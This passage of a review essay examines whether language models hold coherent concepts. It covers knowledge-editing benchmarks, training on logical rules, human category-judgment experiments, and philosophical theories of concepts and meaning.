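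Newer methods of editing weights still often fail to carry an edit through to related facts. *SUIT* (2025) compared three of them on 100 edits about popular subjects. The best scores were 25.7% for logical generalization and 49.7% for combining the new fact with one about its object. All three methods scored zero on questions that reach the edited fact from another subject, such as "Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records?" after an edit to the siblings of Prince, who founded it. Some of the correct answers may not reflect generalization, since *PropMEND* (2025) points out that models can answer some questions in the benchmark by copying from the edited fact.

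### Changing the category itself

Researchers can redefine a category, instead of moving an animal to a different one, and ask the model whether the original members still belong. *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the definitions of 452 concepts with those of other concepts. If "publisher" came to mean "very tall building", for example, Victoria University Press should no longer count as a publisher.

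The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat when the new definition came from an unrelated part of the hierarchy. MEMIT is a version of ROME for editing many facts at once. The last column gives the net percentage of members that left the category.

| Method | New definition learned | Right when reworded | Members that left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 89.1 | 0.4 |
| ROME | 91.8 | 71.2 | 34.5 |
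| MEMIT | 90.9 | 77.9 | 35.6 |
| Definition in the prompt | 88.7 | 87.9 | 2.2 |

Fine-tuning did more than teach the model to repeat a fixed sentence. The model also gave the new definition when questions were reworded. When it wrote definitions freely, GPT-4 judged 366 of them closer to the new meaning and 71 closer to the old one. Yet the model's judgments about what belonged to the category did not change. It may not use definitions to make those judgments. People often don't either, since someone can know that a company is a publisher without having read a definition of the word.

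In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) edited facts in 13 models with up to 123 billion parameters, using hierarchies of school subjects that GPT-4o had written. Edits at the bottom of a hierarchy could reach near-perfect accuracy with few examples, but the maximum accuracy was lower for edits at the top. Of the failures in open-ended answers, 35% involved unwanted changes to related facts and 30% involved contradictions between the new fact and related ones. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the unwanted changes were worse near the top or the bottom.

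### Learning new categories from training text

An edit to a model's concept of a familiar animal has to overcome what the model already knows about it. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by replacing the words in a hierarchy of 110 real categories with invented ones. Dogs became "gruds", mammals became "abmes" and warm-blooded became "rony". The researchers either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, on documents about this hierarchy or put the documents in its prompt.

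The model drew inferences such as "gruds are rony" more often when the documents were in the prompt. Including the documents helped very little with the hardest categories, where the documents stated only the wider category each one belonged to. A model has to rely most on inheritance in these cases.

The researchers also had a model work out conclusions from the documents and added these to the training text. Fine-tuning on the expanded text worked better, and in many cases did better than putting the original documents in the prompt.

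Categories a model has already learned can make new ones harder to learn. Sobotka and colleagues taught models made-up categories through shared properties, then trained them again with the same things grouped differently. The models gradually lost the old grouping, but they learned the new one less well than models that had never learned the old one. Putting a conflicting grouping in the prompt was more effective. Given enough examples, two models with a billion parameters extended new properties according to the prompt's grouping instead of the one from their training.

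How a model encodes relations may also affect whether an edit spreads. In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained small models on 1,000 invented families, leaving out the facts about fathers and mothers for half of the families. All the models learned the facts in their training data, but only some could infer the missing ones.

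The researchers examined one model that inferred over 98% of the missing facts and another that inferred fewer than 40%. In the first model, a bilinear probe of the same form as the one Cao and colleagues used for six relations identified family relations with over 95% accuracy. Edits to the first model spread to reversed and dependent facts, while edits to the second did not. But the two models already differed in how well they generalized before any edit, so the bilinear structure may accompany the spread of edits without causing it.

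### Synonyms and hypernyms as training targets

Another approach changes training so that the model learns concepts from the start. Ordinary training treats "mom" as a mistake if the text says "mother". In *Beyond Tokens*, Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026) further trained Llama-3-8B, accepting any of several nouns as correct. They used about 8,000 sentences from YouTube comments, scientific abstracts and news summaries. For each noun, they collected synonyms or hypernyms from WordNet or from a version of Llama that had read the whole sentence.

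They used the alternatives in two ways. One was to add copies of the sentence with each alternative in place of the noun. The other was to change the training objective to the average of the alternatives' log-probabilities:

(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(*t*ᵢ)

Here *t*₁ to *t*ₙ are the *n* alternatives, and the training objective is to maximize the average. The average is highest when all the alternatives are equally probable, so training rewards the model for giving a rare word the same probability as a common one.

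The next table shows perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. Training used hypernyms chosen in context for the two concept-trained models and repeated copies of the original sentences for the baseline. Each model was tested on text from the same source as its training data.

| Source | Baseline | Added copies | Changed objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube comments | 85.1 | 92.3 | 333.2 |
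| Scientific abstracts | 58.1 | 61.0 | 210.0 |
| News summaries | 37.0 | 39.0 | 399.0 |
| All three | 63.3 | 55.5 | 243.7 |

Adding copies helped only when the model trained on all three sources, and the changed objective made predictions much worse. Iyer and colleagues emphasize that the model trained on added copies had the lowest perplexity on each kind of text, but this result depended on choosing the best training source.

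They also fine-tuned the models on seven classification tasks, such as detecting spam. A baseline model had the highest accuracy, 87.2%, at judging whether one sentence follows from another, and a baseline tied for first at detecting hate speech, so their figures don't support their claim that concept training gave the best results on all seven. The concept-trained group also had more chances to produce the best score, because it had 32 models and the baseline group had only eight. On the sentence task, the 16 models with the changed objective averaged 61%, compared with 83% for the baselines.

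None of the seven tasks tests whether a model knows, for example, that a robin is an animal, so the results don't show whether the training made the models' concepts more consistent. The training could even blur some distinctions, because the paper gives "pie" and "cookie" as synonyms of "cake".

### Training on logical rules

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, trained models directly on logical rules. Suppose *p* is the probability a model gives to "an albatross is a bird" and *q* is the probability it gives to "an albatross is an animal". The loss for the rule that the first implies the second is

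−log(1 − *p*(1 − *q*))

Richardson and colleagues used the expression inside the logarithm to score base models. The method works for any rule of this kind. For transitivity, if the two links have probabilities *p* and *q* and the conclusion has probability *r*, the loss would be −log(1 − *pq*(1 − *r*)).

If *p* and *q* are 0.9 and *r* is 0.4, the transitivity loss is 0.67. Raising *r* to 0.9 reduces the loss to 0.08, but lowering *p* to 0.1 instead reduces it to 0.06. A model can therefore satisfy the rule by rejecting a true link, much as RankAlign could raise agreement by making a model reject true answers. Calanzone and colleagues guard against this by also training the model on whether the starting fact is true.

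Researchers trained Llama-2-7B on rules about implication and negation. The first three columns of scores, which run from 0 to 1, measure accuracy on facts, how often the model's answers respect implications, and how often it gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation.

| Training | Facts | Implication | Negation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 52.3 |
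| Facts only | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 116.9 |
| Implication | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 67.2 |
| Implication and negation | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 62.2 |

The model trained on implication alone did almost perfectly except on negation. It gave the same answer to a statement and its negation 99% of the time, probably because it had learned to answer "true" to nearly everything. Adding negation to the training fixed most of this but reduced accuracy on facts somewhat. The researchers conclude that fluency did not suffer, but perplexity on ordinary text was still 19% higher than before training.

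They also tested inheritance by training the model on the properties of six broad entities, including dogs and cars. Its accuracy score on 432 narrower kinds rose from 0.21 to 0.72. But all the tested facts were true, so a stronger tendency to answer "true" would also raise the score. The model's consistency on reversed implications fell from 0.84 to 0.59, which fits that explanation.

Other methods work out the consequences of a new fact and teach them too. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (2024), the model generates extra training text by writing statements that the new fact implies or contradicts. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules. If an edit changes Alice's father to Carol, the program queries the model for Carol's spouse and then edits the model to make that person Alice's mother. These methods can make a model more useful,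 but a right answer about a consequence the model was taught no longer shows that the model can infer it.

### Why a new fact may fail to spread

When a model learns that a Siamese is a dog but still doesn't answer that a Siamese barks, there are at least three possible explanations, and each predicts a different pattern of answers.

| Explanation | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| The edit changed only a form of words | The model calls a Siamese a dog in the edited sentence but not in other wordings, and no properties of dogs carry over |
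| The model never linked barking to dogs | Before the edit, the model also fails to say that dogs bark |
| The model also stores "meows" with "Siamese" | A Siamese still meows, but an invented animal that the model learns is a dog barks |

The fine-tuning results in TAXI best fit a change in wording, since the model gave the new category 98% of the time but did no better than chance on the properties that should have changed. When Powell and colleagues asked for a member of the new category, as in "One type of dog is a ___", the model named the edited member in only 5% of cases after fine-tuning and 10% after ROME. This is weaker evidence of a wording change for ROME, because its edit takes effect only after the model has read "Siamese", which this prompt doesn't contain. A change in wording also can't explain why ROME raised the score on changed properties from 14% to 43%.

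Some of the failures probably occurred because the model lacked the relevant facts. Before any edit, Llama-2 answered 78% of the questions about unchanged properties correctly. If it was equally accurate about the properties of the new categories, missing facts would account for about 22 of the 53 percentage points it lost when the prompt contained the new fact. Missing facts can't explain the failures in RippleEdits, because Cohen and colleagues had checked that the model could produce the relevant facts.

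If properties are also stored with individual kinds, familiar kinds should be harder to change. In TAXI they were slightly harder, and after edits with ROME the model got 40% of the changed properties right for typical kinds and 45% for rarer ones. RippleEdits found a larger gap in the same direction between popular and random subjects. But the model still had trouble with Lampinen and colleagues' invented categories, which had no old properties to interfere.

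The wrong answers would be more informative than the scores. TAXI's options included the old property, so counting how often the model chose "meow" over an unrelated sound would show whether it had survived, but Powell and colleagues report only the share of right answers. Cohen and colleagues did sort 200 sampled failures after ROME edits to LLaMA. The model kept its old answer in 20.5% of them, gave no real answer in 45%, and gave a different wrong answer or unrelated text in the rest. In most of these cases, the edit had disturbed the old belief without replacing it with the right one.

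## How people do on the same kinds of test

A model that answers three of the four questions in a cluster correctly still fails the cluster. Psychologists have known since the 1980s that people often give inconsistent answers too, so this standard is not a fair way to compare models with people.

Hampton (1982), in *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories*, asked 20 students whether various objects were chairs, beds, lamps, shelves or cases, and whether the objects and the five categories were furniture. All 20 said that a chair is furniture. Ten said that a car seat is a chair but not furniture, while eight said that it is both. If the relation "is a kind of" is transitive, those ten contradicted themselves. Among all the cases where a student counted the middle category (such as chair) as furniture, 22% had this pattern.

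In a second experiment, with 22 students and eight general categories, the rate was 21%, ranging from 2% for saws as tools to 44% for knives as kitchen utensils. Every student agreed that a flick-knife is a knife and that knives are kitchen utensils, but denied that a flick-knife is a kitchen utensil. After considering all the exceptions, the students rated the general statements again and showed no sign of changing their minds.

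Hampton picked objects that seemed likely to produce the effect, so these figures don't show how often people contradict themselves in ordinary life. But for most categories the contradictions kept occurring on the same objects, so they weren't random.

Some of these intransitive answers may have come from words with two meanings. A rocky ledge is perhaps a "shelf" only in a metaphorical sense. If so, students who kept to the literal sense should have said that the ledge is neither a shelf nor furniture. Hampton checked this for the 44 objects on which between a quarter and three-quarters of students gave intransitive answers. In the remaining answers, students put the object in neither category 230 times and in both 232 times. Double meanings could therefore explain the intransitive answers for at most about half of these objects.

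### Typicality and similarity

Hampton's explanation relies on typicality, which is how good an example of a category people consider something to be. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. *Family Resemblances* (Rosch and Mervis, 1975) reports that the most typical members of a category share few attributes with members of contrasting categories. In experiments with artificial categories, how closely an item resembled the rest of its category was related to how easily people learned it and how quickly they identified it.

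If people judge membership by similarity to a typical example, transitivity can fail. A car seat resembles a chair because it has a back and people sit on it. A chair resembles other furniture because it has legs and is found in homes. These features differ, so a car seat may have too little in common with other furniture to count as furniture.

The students' answers may still have been logical. Hampton expects most would have said "no" if asked whether *all* chairs are furniture. On this view, "A chair is furniture" is a generic statement that allows exceptions, like some of the questions about surgeons in the cluster tests. A model that gives the same answers as Hampton's students may just be using "is a" the way English speakers do.

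### When the question says "all"

People make mistakes even when asked about all members of a category. *The Inverse Conjunction Fallacy* (Jönsson and Hampton, 2006) describes two effects that the psychologist Steven Sloman reported in the 1990s. For example, people thought the fact that all animals use norepinephrine as a neurotransmitter was a stronger argument that all mammals do than that all reptiles do, although both conclusions follow with certainty. They also found a conclusion about robins more convincing when it was based on a fact about all birds than on the same fact about all animals. Both effects disappeared in a 1998 experiment where Sloman stated the category relation as part of the argument. People seem to know the rule of inheritance but do not always apply it without a reminder.

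To test beliefs about familiar things, Jönsson and Hampton wrote 28 pairs of statements such as "All sofas have back rests" and "All uncomfortable handmade sofas have back rests". Anyone who accepts the first should accept the second. The table shows the results of four of their experiments.

| Students | How they saw the two statements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | Only one statement from each pair | They accepted 72% of the general statements and 51% of the narrower ones |
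| 21 | Both, about 18 statements apart | When they accepted the general statement, they rejected the narrower one 27% of the time |
| 19 | Side by side, judging each true or false | When they accepted the general statement, they rejected the narrower one 17% of the time |
| 18 | Side by side, choosing the likelier | They chose the general statement for 46% of pairs and called the two equally likely for 50% |

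Random slips can't account for all of this. In the second experiment, students accepted the general statement and rejected the narrower one for 20% of all pairs, but did the reverse, which is logically possible, for only 8%. Careless answers should produce both patterns.

Putting the statements side by side reduced the contradictions. The rate fell further, to 9% of all pairs, when the researchers left out six pairs in which some people doubted that the narrower group belonged to the wider one (such as "futuristic fruit wagons" and wagons). The reverse pattern occurred in 4% of pairs, and the difference was no longer significant on the strictest test. In a separate experiment with 69 students, replacing "all" with "every single" or "100%" made no reliable difference.

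Jönsson and Hampton think people judge such statements by how strongly a property belongs to their idea of the thing, instead of searching for exceptions. Having a back rest is central to the idea of a sofa but not to that of an uncomfortable handmade object. When people combine the two ideas, they give the property less weight than they do for sofas alone. If its weight were 0.9 for sofas and 0.1 for uncomfortable handmade objects, the average would be 0.5, which could turn a confident "yes" into a doubtful one.

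The order of the statements made no significant difference, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that the narrower statement makes people think of exceptions. "All young jungle ravens are black" may remind someone that young birds often differ in colour from adults. If so, reading it first should also make people doubt that all ravens are black.

Neither set of experiments provides a human score for the clusters about medical specialists or music genres. Hampton chose awkward objects, and Jönsson and Hampton chose unusual descriptions, whereas the clusters came from links in a graph. The potemkin study has no human baseline either. People can also do much better when the task makes the rule clear, as the TAXI experiment's instructions did.

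### Thirty concepts, three tasks

People's answers can be coherent in a broader sense even if some of them conflict. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested whether different tasks reveal the same arrangement of concepts. They used 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians, such as a hammer, an axe, a cobra and a toad, and estimated how similar the concepts were in three ways:

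- **Features:** People listed the features of each thing, and others checked which things had which features. Two things are similar if they share many features.
- **Triplets:** People decided which of two words was closer in meaning to a third.
- **Ratings:** People rated the similarity of every pair on a scale from 1 to 7.

Each task gives a map on which similar things are close together. To compare two maps, the researchers calculated the proportion of the variation in one map's distances that the other map accounts for, from 0 to 1. The human data came from different groups of people, with the feature data from Dutch speakers in Belgium and the rest from English speakers in the United States.

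The researchers gave the same three tasks to GPT-3, a model that was already several years behind the best by 2026.

| Maps compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features and triplets | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Features and ratings | 0.84 | below 0.50 |
| Triplets and ratings | 0.72 | below 0.50 |

Suresh and colleagues conclude that people's answers draw on a stable core of concepts, and that language models' answers may not. But their comparison of GPT-3's maps with the human ones suggests a narrower explanation.

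| GPT-3's map | People's features | People's triplets | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Triplets | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Ratings | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.51 |

GPT-3's features and triplets both matched the human maps fairly well, and only its ratings were far off. Its feature map accounted for 89% of the variation in people's ratings but less than half of the variation in GPT-3's own ratings. GPT-3 may have arranged the concepts reasonably but been bad at expressing that arrangement on a seven-point scale. Two other models, FLAN-T5-XXL and FLAN-UL2, did the triplet and rating tasks. FLAN-T5-XXL's ratings did not even separate the tools from the animals.

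The human figures also benefit from combining many people's answers in each map. Ten people rated every pair, for example, so one odd rating had little effect. The groups' combined answers agree across the three tasks, but one person's three maps might agree less well.

The choice of concepts also affects agreement between tasks. The largest distances on the human maps are between tools and animals, so the maps from two tasks can agree closely just because both separate those groups. Thirty kinds of animal would be a harder test. When the researchers had some models reason before answering, the models' maps became more like people's, but agreement between tasks improved for only some of those models and remained below the human level.

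### Six relations

Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2024) compared people and models more directly in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models and Humans*. (The same group later built the probe for six relations.) They gave 48 people and six models unfinished sentences such as "A wall is a part of a ___" and checked the answers against lists based mainly on WordNet. The models were two versions of BERT, two versions of the similar RoBERTa, and two Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

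| Measure | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct, antonyms | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| First answer correct, other five relations | 0.54–0.75 | about 0.30 |
| Both words of a pair lead to each other, antonyms | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Both words of a pair lead to each other, synonyms | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Pairs of relations told apart, out of 30 | 21.3 | 12.3 |

The third and fourth rows measure symmetry. If "reply" is among the first five synonyms given for "answer", then "answer" should be among the first five given for "reply". People failed this test for about a third of the synonym pairs. A failure is not necessarily a contradiction, because someone may accept that the two words are synonyms but think of five others first.

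The lists also missed some good answers. People and all six models said that a professor is part of a university in response to six of the seven prompts for that relation, but the lists did not include this answer.

Part of the gap between people and models comes from the instructions. The researchers told people to answer with single nouns, but gave the models only the unfinished sentence. For "An answer is similar to a ___", Llama 3 70B's three most likely words included "but", which is a plausible way to continue a text but can't be a synonym. The researchers also pooled answers from four people for each sentence. A fairer test would give instructions to models that can follow them.

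The kinds of mistakes people and models made are more informative than their scores. People tended to confuse synonyms with hypernyms and hyponyms, which are close in meaning. The BERT and RoBERTa models often gave antonyms whatever relation they were tested on. When asked what an answer is similar to, five of the six models put "question" first, while people said "response", "reply" and "solution". Cao and colleagues suggest that antonyms are easy for models to learn because they often appear together, in phrases like "day or night". People also did best on antonyms, but they did not give them in place of synonyms as the models did.

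### Telling the two kinds of inconsistency apart

Two models can contradict themselves equally often for different reasons. One may be unsure about borderline cases, as people are, while the other makes mistakes unrelated to how typical an item is of its category. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked 30 students in two separate sessions whether items belonged to categories, using 540 pairs such as apple and fruit. The students gave stable answers about typical members, such as chairs for furniture, and unrelated things, such as cucumbers, but often changed their answers about cases in between, such as bookends.

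The same procedure would work for a model. The next table shows how often two invented models change their answers when asked again. Each type has the same number of questions.

| | Typical members | Borderline cases | Unrelated things | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 28% | 1% | 10% |
| Model B | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Both models change 10% of their answers, but only Model A follows the human pattern. Model B is less reliable in practice because it is as likely to change its answer about a chair as about a bookend.

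To extend the test to contradictions, researchers could take four steps:

1. They choose chains such as car seat, chair and furniture, and have people rate how typical each object is of both categories. Every atypical object has a typical partner, such as a kitchen chair.
2. They ask the model about all three links many times and in several wordings, with and without "every".
3. They count how often the model accepts the first two links but rejects the third, and compare typical objects with atypical ones.
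4. They put the same questions to two groups of people. The agreement between the groups shows how closely a model could be expected to match either one.

If a model is inconsistent in the way people are, it should contradict itself mostly about atypical objects, even when the wording changes. It should also contradict itself less when the question states the links, as Sloman's participants did. If the contradictions depend on one awkward wording, or appear equally often for kitchen chairs and car seats, typicality does not explain them.

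Jönsson and Hampton's sofa example provides a second version of the test. When a description is added to a general statement without the word "all", people believe the statement less, and their belief falls further if the description is unusual. A model that reasons the same way should therefore accept "Comfortable leather sofas have back rests" more readily than "Uncomfortable handmade sofas have back rests".

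The names of typical things also tend to be more common, so a model may do badly on an atypical object only because the object rarely appears in its training data. Cao and colleagues found only weak correlations between word frequency and their scores, but they measured the words a model supplied. A test of contradictions would need typical and atypical objects with equally common names.

Researchers have carried out parts of such a test. In the study of whether robins are "daxable", models, much like people, were more likely to extend a property between similar things, but the researchers scored single answers rather than contradictions between them. Models were unusually inconsistent on music genres, where people also disagree about the boundaries. This fits the human pattern, although no one rated how typical each genre was.

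Cao and colleagues measured typicality directly by comparing the ranking of a model's answers with the ranking of people's answers. Half of the score depended on giving the same first answer, and half on how closely the rest of the list matched. No model scored above 0.3 for hypernyms, holonyms or synonyms, and the best scored about 0.4 for antonyms. These scores are hard to interpret because the human ranking for each sentence came from only four people. Another four people would not have matched it perfectly, and the study does not report how close they would have come.

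## What a failure says about the concept behind it

Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Must every surgeon be certified?" and "no" to "Must every cardiac surgeon be certified?" This inconsistency has at least five possible explanations, each of which predicts different answers to further questions, so it doesn't by itself show that the model lacks the concept of a surgeon.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
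|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the concept | It also fails at other tasks, such as telling surgeons from other doctors | It succeeds at varied tasks whose wording gives no clue to the answer |
| It has a different concept | It consistently excludes heart surgeons, brain surgeons and other specialists from "surgeons" | It agrees that a cardiac surgeon is a surgeon |
| Different wordings call up different representations | Its answer changes when the question says "heart surgeon", and a new fact taught in one wording doesn't carry over to the other | It fails in every wording, or the new fact carries over |
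| It has the concept but doesn't use it in answering | A reminder that cardiac surgeons are surgeons corrects the answer | The reminder works no better than an irrelevant sentence |
| The question was ambiguous | A more precise question removes the failure, and people also give conflicting answers to the original | The failure survives a precise question |

More than one explanation can be true at once. The model might also be missing a concept other than "surgeon". If it also accepts that every pilot needs a licence but denies that airline pilots need one, the problem is probably its understanding of "every" or of inheritance in general.

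If a model had a different but stable concept, its errors would be predictable. For example, it might use "surgeon" only for general surgeons. But it could also make that error if it had the ordinary concept and a false belief about who counts as a surgeon. The entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of someone who thinks arthritis occurs in muscles. On most philosophical theories of reference, that person still has the concept of arthritis but is wrong about the disease. The model's answers could be the same either way, so further questions may not settle which description is right.

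A model can also give answers that vary with the wording while using a single concept. The encyclopedia distinguishes a concept from the information stored with it, and people use different parts of that information on different occasions. Someone planning to hunt birds and someone who wants one as a pet may share a concept of birds but think of different facts about them. A model could likewise have one concept of a surgeon but retrieve different facts for "cardiac surgeon" and "heart surgeon".

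Some methods hide this variation. Sahu and colleagues, for example, took only the most likely answer across several wordings, which reduces noise but discards the evidence that different wordings activate different representations.

A reminder can show that a model has a concept it isn't using, as long as the reminder doesn't give away the answer. The prompt should state that a cardiac surgeon is a surgeon but leave out the rule about certification. For comparison, researchers could try an irrelevant sentence of the same form, such as "A cardiac surgeon is a hospital employee". They should also repeat the original question, because an occasional failure is probably a slip.

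In this example, "certified" is ambiguous because it could refer to a general surgical certificate in the first question and a heart surgery certificate in the second. Naming the certificate would remove the ambiguity.

### Whether a concept's links are part of it

According to conceptual-role theory, a concept's content depends on its links to other concepts, especially the inferences people make with it. In *Holism, Mental and Semantic* (1998), the philosopher Ned Block gives the example of physics students, who learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" together by solving problems, because no definition explains these terms in words they already understand.

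Philosophers disagree about which links are part of a concept's meaning, and molecularists include only a few. They might say that "unmarried" is part of the meaning of "bachelor" but "dislikes commitment" is not. On this view, "A cardiac surgeon is a surgeon" could be part of the meaning of "cardiac surgeon", while the rule about certification is only a fact about surgeons, since a country could abolish certification without changing what "surgeon" means. A model that denies the rule for cardiac surgeons is then wrong about the world or has failed to draw an inference, but its concept may be intact.

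Many philosophers doubt that anyone can draw a principled line between the two kinds of link. Holists conclude that every link counts. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that no two people would then share a concept, because any two people disagree about something. It would also be impossible to change your mind. If I accept the sentence "Bernini stole the lead from the Pantheon" and later reject it, I have changed the inferences I draw from it, so for a holist I have rejected a different claim from the one I accepted. Similarly, adding a single fact about surgeons to a language model's prompt would replace its concept of a surgeon with a new one.

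Block describes several replies. One treats sameness of meaning as a matter of degree, so that two people's concepts of a surgeon can be very similar without being identical. Another, from the philosopher David Lewis, requires only most of the links. If five inferences are central to "surgeon" and a thinker needs any four, a model can miss one and still have the concept. A third reply divides meaning into what a word refers to, which people can share, and its role in each person's thinking, which varies. Block also rejects the argument that every link must count because no sharp line separates the links that count from those that don't. Similarly, no exact number of hairs separates bald people from others, but it doesn't follow that everyone is bald.

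The reply from similarity has a gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014, revised October 2026) points out that two people have similar concepts of a cat only if they share beliefs such as "cats are mammals", but a holist can't assume that they mean the same thing by "mammal". Combining the similarity reply with the third reply helps, because beliefs can then count as shared if they refer to the same things.

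The revised entry also says that holism seems to follow from theories that explain a word's meaning by its pattern of use in a body of text, an approach it associates with large language models. In a model, researchers can at least measure how similar two representations are. But the choice of measure matters, since cosine similarity barely separated synonyms from antonyms in Llama.

### Concepts without links

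Atomists hold that a concept's links to other concepts are not part of it. Fodor argues in *Having Concepts* (2004) that having the concept of a dog is just being able to think about dogs as dogs. He rejects the common view that having a concept means being able to draw certain inferences or sort things correctly, which are the abilities that most tests of language models measure.

One of Fodor's arguments is that sorting things correctly isn't enough to show that someone has a concept. If every dog barks and nothing else does, someone can separate dogs from other things by listening for barks, without having the concept of a dog. A model might similarly pick out surgeons by looking for the word "operate" in each description. Researchers can try to rule this out with unusual cases, such as a surgeon described without that word, but Fodor thinks this can never be enough. Some concepts, such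 as "two" and "the only even prime", apply to exactly the same things in every possible case, so sorting can't show which of them someone is using.

Another argument is about how concepts combine. Someone who can think of "blue" and "night-flying" can also think of a night-flying bluebird. But blue things are easiest to recognize in daylight, and night-flying birds are easiest to recognize at night. A person can therefore be good at recognizing each kind without being good at recognizing the combination, so Fodor concludes that concepts can't consist of such skills.

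If Fodor is right, the model's mistake about cardiac surgeons could be a failure of knowledge or reasoning that leaves its concept of a surgeon untouched. But atomists have to explain what makes a concept about surgeons. Many of them say it is a causal connection between the concept and the things it stands for. Critics reply that if people sometimes mistake dentists for surgeons, dentists also cause them to use the concept, and it is hard to explain why the concept doesn't mean "surgeon or dentist". *Meaning Holism* reports no agreed solution. It adds that causal theories don't work well for words such as "of" and "unless", which don't stand for a kind of thing.

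Fodor's view also gives researchers little to test. On this view, a model has the concept of a surgeon if it can think about surgeons as such, but the view includes no way to find out whether it can.

### Combining a concept with others

According to the generality constraint, which the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed in 1982, someone who can think that *a* is *F* must also be able to think that *a* is *G*, for any property *G* they have a concept of, and that *b* is *F*, for any other thing *b* they can think about. For example, someone who can think that Ann is a surgeon and that Ben is tired can also think that Ben is a surgeon.

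The model in the example doesn't violate this constraint. In Evans's sense, thinking that cardiac surgeons must be certified requires only entertaining the idea, not believing it, so a model that denies the claim may still have entertained it. Many of the COMPS models came closer to violating the constraint when they gave a property to whichever invented word came last, as if they could not combine the property with the other word.

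Clapp and Duhau, in *Varieties of the generality constraint*, show that Evans's constraint leaves three things open: what counts as being able to do something, what counts as entertaining a thought, and which combinations a thinker must be able to entertain. A strict reading of all three may exclude people as well as models. Evans himself allowed exceptions for odd combinations such as "Caesar is prime" and suggested that the constraint might be an ideal that human thought only approximates. A loose reading would be almost trivial. *The generality of particular thought* also rejects a strong version of the constraint in favor of a weaker one.

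These choices strongly affect whether a language model passes. If entertaining a thought only requires producing a grammatical sentence, almost any current model passes. If it requires knowing what would make the thought true, the model should also be able to describe a hospital where general surgeons need a certificate but cardiac surgeons don't, and say which of its staff may operate.

### Whether text can give words meaning

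On another view, the model's answers about surgeons don't matter, because a model trained only on text has no concept of a surgeon. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system can't learn meaning from the form of language alone. They imagine an octopus that eavesdrops on two people's conversation and learns to use their words. It can say sensible things about coconuts, but it has never connected the word with any object, so it could not find a coconut if someone asked for one. If they are right, the octopus would lack the concept of a coconut even if everything it said about coconuts were consistent.

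The best-known reply comes from conceptual-role theory. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) argues that the octopus example relies on the assumption that meaning depends on reference. People understand "justice", which has no obvious object, and "perpetual motion machine", which can't have one. Even "postage stamp" doesn't depend on any particular kind of object. A stamp could be made of glass, too small to see, or tracked entirely online, as long as it has the right links to payment, letters and delivery.

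Piantadosi and Hill also explain how text could teach a model such links. People can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. In the same way, human concepts produced the text, so a model that learns to predict it may recover some of the relations between those concepts. They don't claim that the result matches human meaning. They treat reference as one part of a concept's role, important for some concepts and not others, so the octopus knows only part of what "coconut" means.

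*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that the links between human concepts depend on sensory experience and social norms, so a model may copy the structure of those concepts without their meaning. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) likewise holds that even theories that base meaning on inference require some interaction with the world.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two other replies to Bender and Koller. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that people can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him, because they belong to a community that has long used his name. Models trained on that community's text might be able to refer to things in the same way. Pavlick argues that researchers should settle the question by studying models' internal representations instead of using thought experiments.

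Some evidence supports Piantadosi and Hill on structure. After testing how models name and organize thousands of objects, Xu and colleagues concluded that predicting language is enough to produce human-like representations of concepts. Bender and Koller could accept this similarity and still deny that the representations refer to anything. Their argument also applies only to systems trained on text alone, and some newer models process images too. Researchers were already divided over text-only models in a 2022 survey cited by *Agentic Large Language Models*, in which about half of those working on language technology agreed that such models could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

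### Four standards for belief

Researchers can look inside a model without first settling what meaning is. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for deciding whether an internal representation works like a belief. Each standard is a matter of degree. The last column applies the standards to a probe that reads from a model's hidden states whether the model represents a statement as true.

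| Standard | What it requires | Test in the surgeon example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right about settled facts that the model should know | Does the probe read "Surgeons perform operations" as true and "Surgeons are a kind of lawyer" as false? |
| Coherence | Its judgements fit together logically and don't change when someone rewords a statement | If the probe reads the general rule and "Cardiac surgeons are surgeons" as true, does it also read the rule for cardiac surgeons as true? |
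| Uniformity | The same method of reading it works across subjects | Does a probe trained on statements about cities also work for medical jobs? |
| Use | The model relies on it to decide what to write | If researchers change "Cardiac surgeons are surgeons" from true to false inside the model, does its advice on whom a hospital may hire change? |

If the probe classifies all three statements in the coherence test as true but the model still answers "no" about cardiac surgeons, the model probably has the right information and isn't using it. If the probe classifies the last statement as false, the inconsistency seems to exist inside the model as well as in its answers.

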